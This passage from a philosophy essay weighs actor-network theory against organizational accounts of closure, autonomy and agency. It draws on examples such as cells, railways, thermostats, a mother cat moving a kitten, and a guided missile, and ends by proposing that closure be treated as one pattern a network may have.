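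Beings of reproduction, such as horses, succeed by continuing from one moment or generation to the next, and fail by disappearing. With technical beings, someone meets an obstacle and takes an ingenious detour through other materials, and success depends on whether the resulting arrangement works. A saddle exists because of such a detour.

This brings Latour closer to the organizational theorists, but he draws his line in a different place. His mode of reproduction includes inert things, which he calls lines of force, as well as living lineages. A mountain therefore shares a mode with a horse, even though it does not make its own parts, which is the difference that matters to organizational theorists. A single object can also fall under more than one mode. The yeast that makes Miriam's insulin reproduces itself and also does a job that engineers gave it.

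Latour abandoned Callon's version of symmetry, which required one vocabulary for everything in a dispute. He now changes vocabulary from one mode to the next. He still does not divide the world in advance into human subjects and natural objects, since none of the fifteen modes matches either category.

Latour's more important concession is that tracing a network could not show his anthropologist how law differs from religion. The method's failure to show how a bacterium differs from an outboard motor is therefore no evidence that the two are alike. This counts against the dissolving argument, which Latour has the best claim to defend.

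### Does the observer decide where closure lies?

Actor-network theorists can reply that the fact they are accused of ignoring may depend on what their critics choose to look at. Montévil and Mossio's definitions depend on a time scale and a description of the system, so closure might appear or disappear if the time scale or the list of parts changed.

A cell replaces very little of itself in a tenth of a second, so over that time it looks like a fixed device. A railway company replaces nearly all its track, trains and staff over fifty years. If its workshops and training schools are included, the railway looks rather like something that rebuilds itself over that period, though a single locomotive does not.

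In *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, Cummins (2014) makes this kind of objection with an example from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, whose three conditions for agency Tomczyk later applied to patients and their devices. A mother cat moves a kitten closer to keep it warm. Barandiaran and colleagues say the kitten has not acted, because its mother moved it. Cummins suggests treating the whole family as the system. The movement then starts inside the system and serves it, so the family seems to have acted. Cummins admits that a cat and her kittens may be a poor candidate for a single system. More generally, observers may reach different verdicts if they change the time scale, the spatial scale or the level of detail.

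An organizational theorist can reply that although the observer chooses the question, facts about the system determine the answer. Whether we can drive from Dublin to Rome depends on whether ferries count, but once we have settled that, geography determines the answer. As Fulda summarizes the organizational account, closure is a feature of how a system is physically put together.

Some time scales are also plainly unsuitable. A cell renews its parts over minutes, hours or days, so watching it for a tenth of a second cannot show that it lacks closure.

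This answer is convincing for simple machines, because a thermostat doesn't make its own switch on any time scale. Including an electrician in the system would help, but only because the electrician can make or buy a switch. The railway, like the AI company, depends on people it did not produce.

The answer is weaker where one system sits inside another, as a rabbit does within the planet's cycles, and where the parts are hard to identify. The language model that maintains its own storage software is part of a small closed loop if the parts are patterns of data, but not if they are disks and chips. The definition does not specify which to count. Organizational theorists can argue for the hardware, but they cannot settle the choice just by examining the machine.

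### Separating agency from autonomy

Part of the disagreement is about the word "agency", which Cummins proposes to separate from autonomy. Autonomy here means organizational closure, though Cummins uses the term loosely enough to include flames and tornadoes. An observer can establish that a system is autonomous without caring what happens to it. But to call something an agent, Cummins says, is to "take sides" and feel some empathy with a thing that strives as we do. In a tennis doubles match, each team might be an agent in this sense, but Cummins sees no agent made up of all four players.

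The separation is useful because we can find out whether a machine rebuilds its parts without first agreeing on whether to call it an agent. Empathy is a poor test of agency, however, because many people feel more of it for a chatbot than for the bacteria in a drain. Cummins tries to prevent this problem by requiring that the values we recognize be grounded in the system's own identity. But then whether the system counts as an agent depends mostly on that identity, not on our empathy.

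Actor-network theorists also separate agency from closure, but they treat agency as the easier of the two to have, since a speed bump has it. For Cummins, agency requires more than autonomy. If we call what a speed bump has "minimal agency", much of the dispute over who acts goes away. Both sides can say that the speed bump slows the cars and has no purpose of its own, though they still have to settle what to say about purpose.

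### Two possible reconciliations

Perhaps the theories answer different questions. Actor-network theorists ask how an arrangement came together and what each participant contributes to it. Organizational theorists ask what a part is for and whose continued existence it serves. Callon's scallop study fits this division well, since he did not need a theory of what a byssus is for, and a biologist can explain it without mentioning CNEXO.

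Latour's reply about scope implies this division of questions, and if he accepts it, he can no longer claim that the other side's question is confused. The questions also overlap more than the division suggests. Latour said that his two columns measured the function of a hinge, and anyone who wants to know what keeps an insulin pump running will need fieldwork much like Mol and Law's.

The other reconciliation treats closure as one pattern that a network may have. *Reassembling the Social* hints at this. Latour borrows "society" from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who used it for any composite thing that lasts and is "self-sustaining". Latour adds that a society must keep recruiting new members to last, and he applies the idea to bodies, institutions and even some historical events.

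Actor-network theorists would have to label their links to pick out this special case, because "makes a difference to" covers recruiting a part, using it up and producing it. A government ministry recruits clerks it did not produce, while a cell makes its own enzymes. With labeled links, a researcher could look for a set of lasting parts that help to produce one another. Garson's gas leak shows that not every loop would qualify.

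This second proposal is the better one, because it gives each side something it lacks. Organizational theorists would gain a method for studying the contracts, routines and spare parts that machines depend on. Actor-network theorists would gain a partial account of what makes an attachment good for the thing attached, which Latour did not explain in general terms. He wrote that a puppet's strings can carry either autonomy or enslavement, depending on how they are held, and that being free means being "well-attached" rather than having no ties. Closure adds that a good attachment helps maintain a system that maintains itself.

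Still, finding a pattern in a network is not the same as finding a purpose. Fulda argues that organizational theorists conflate being necessary for survival with being the right way to reach a goal. An animal that lunges at an insect and misses has failed to reach its goal, but it usually survives. Fulda would therefore have biologists first identify agents by how flexibly they pursue their goals, and then use closure to explain how the agents' bodies make such behavior possible. Physicists similarly define viscosity by how a liquid flows and explain it by the liquid's molecules.

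A guided missile might pass the behavioral test, but Fulda rules it out because, like the thermostat's, its goal came from its designers. So even this view requires tracing where a goal came from. Actor-network theorists are well prepared to do this for a missile by studying the engineers, the contractor and the air force, but for a hungry cheetah they would need help from biologists, as Collins and Yearley said they did for the scallops.
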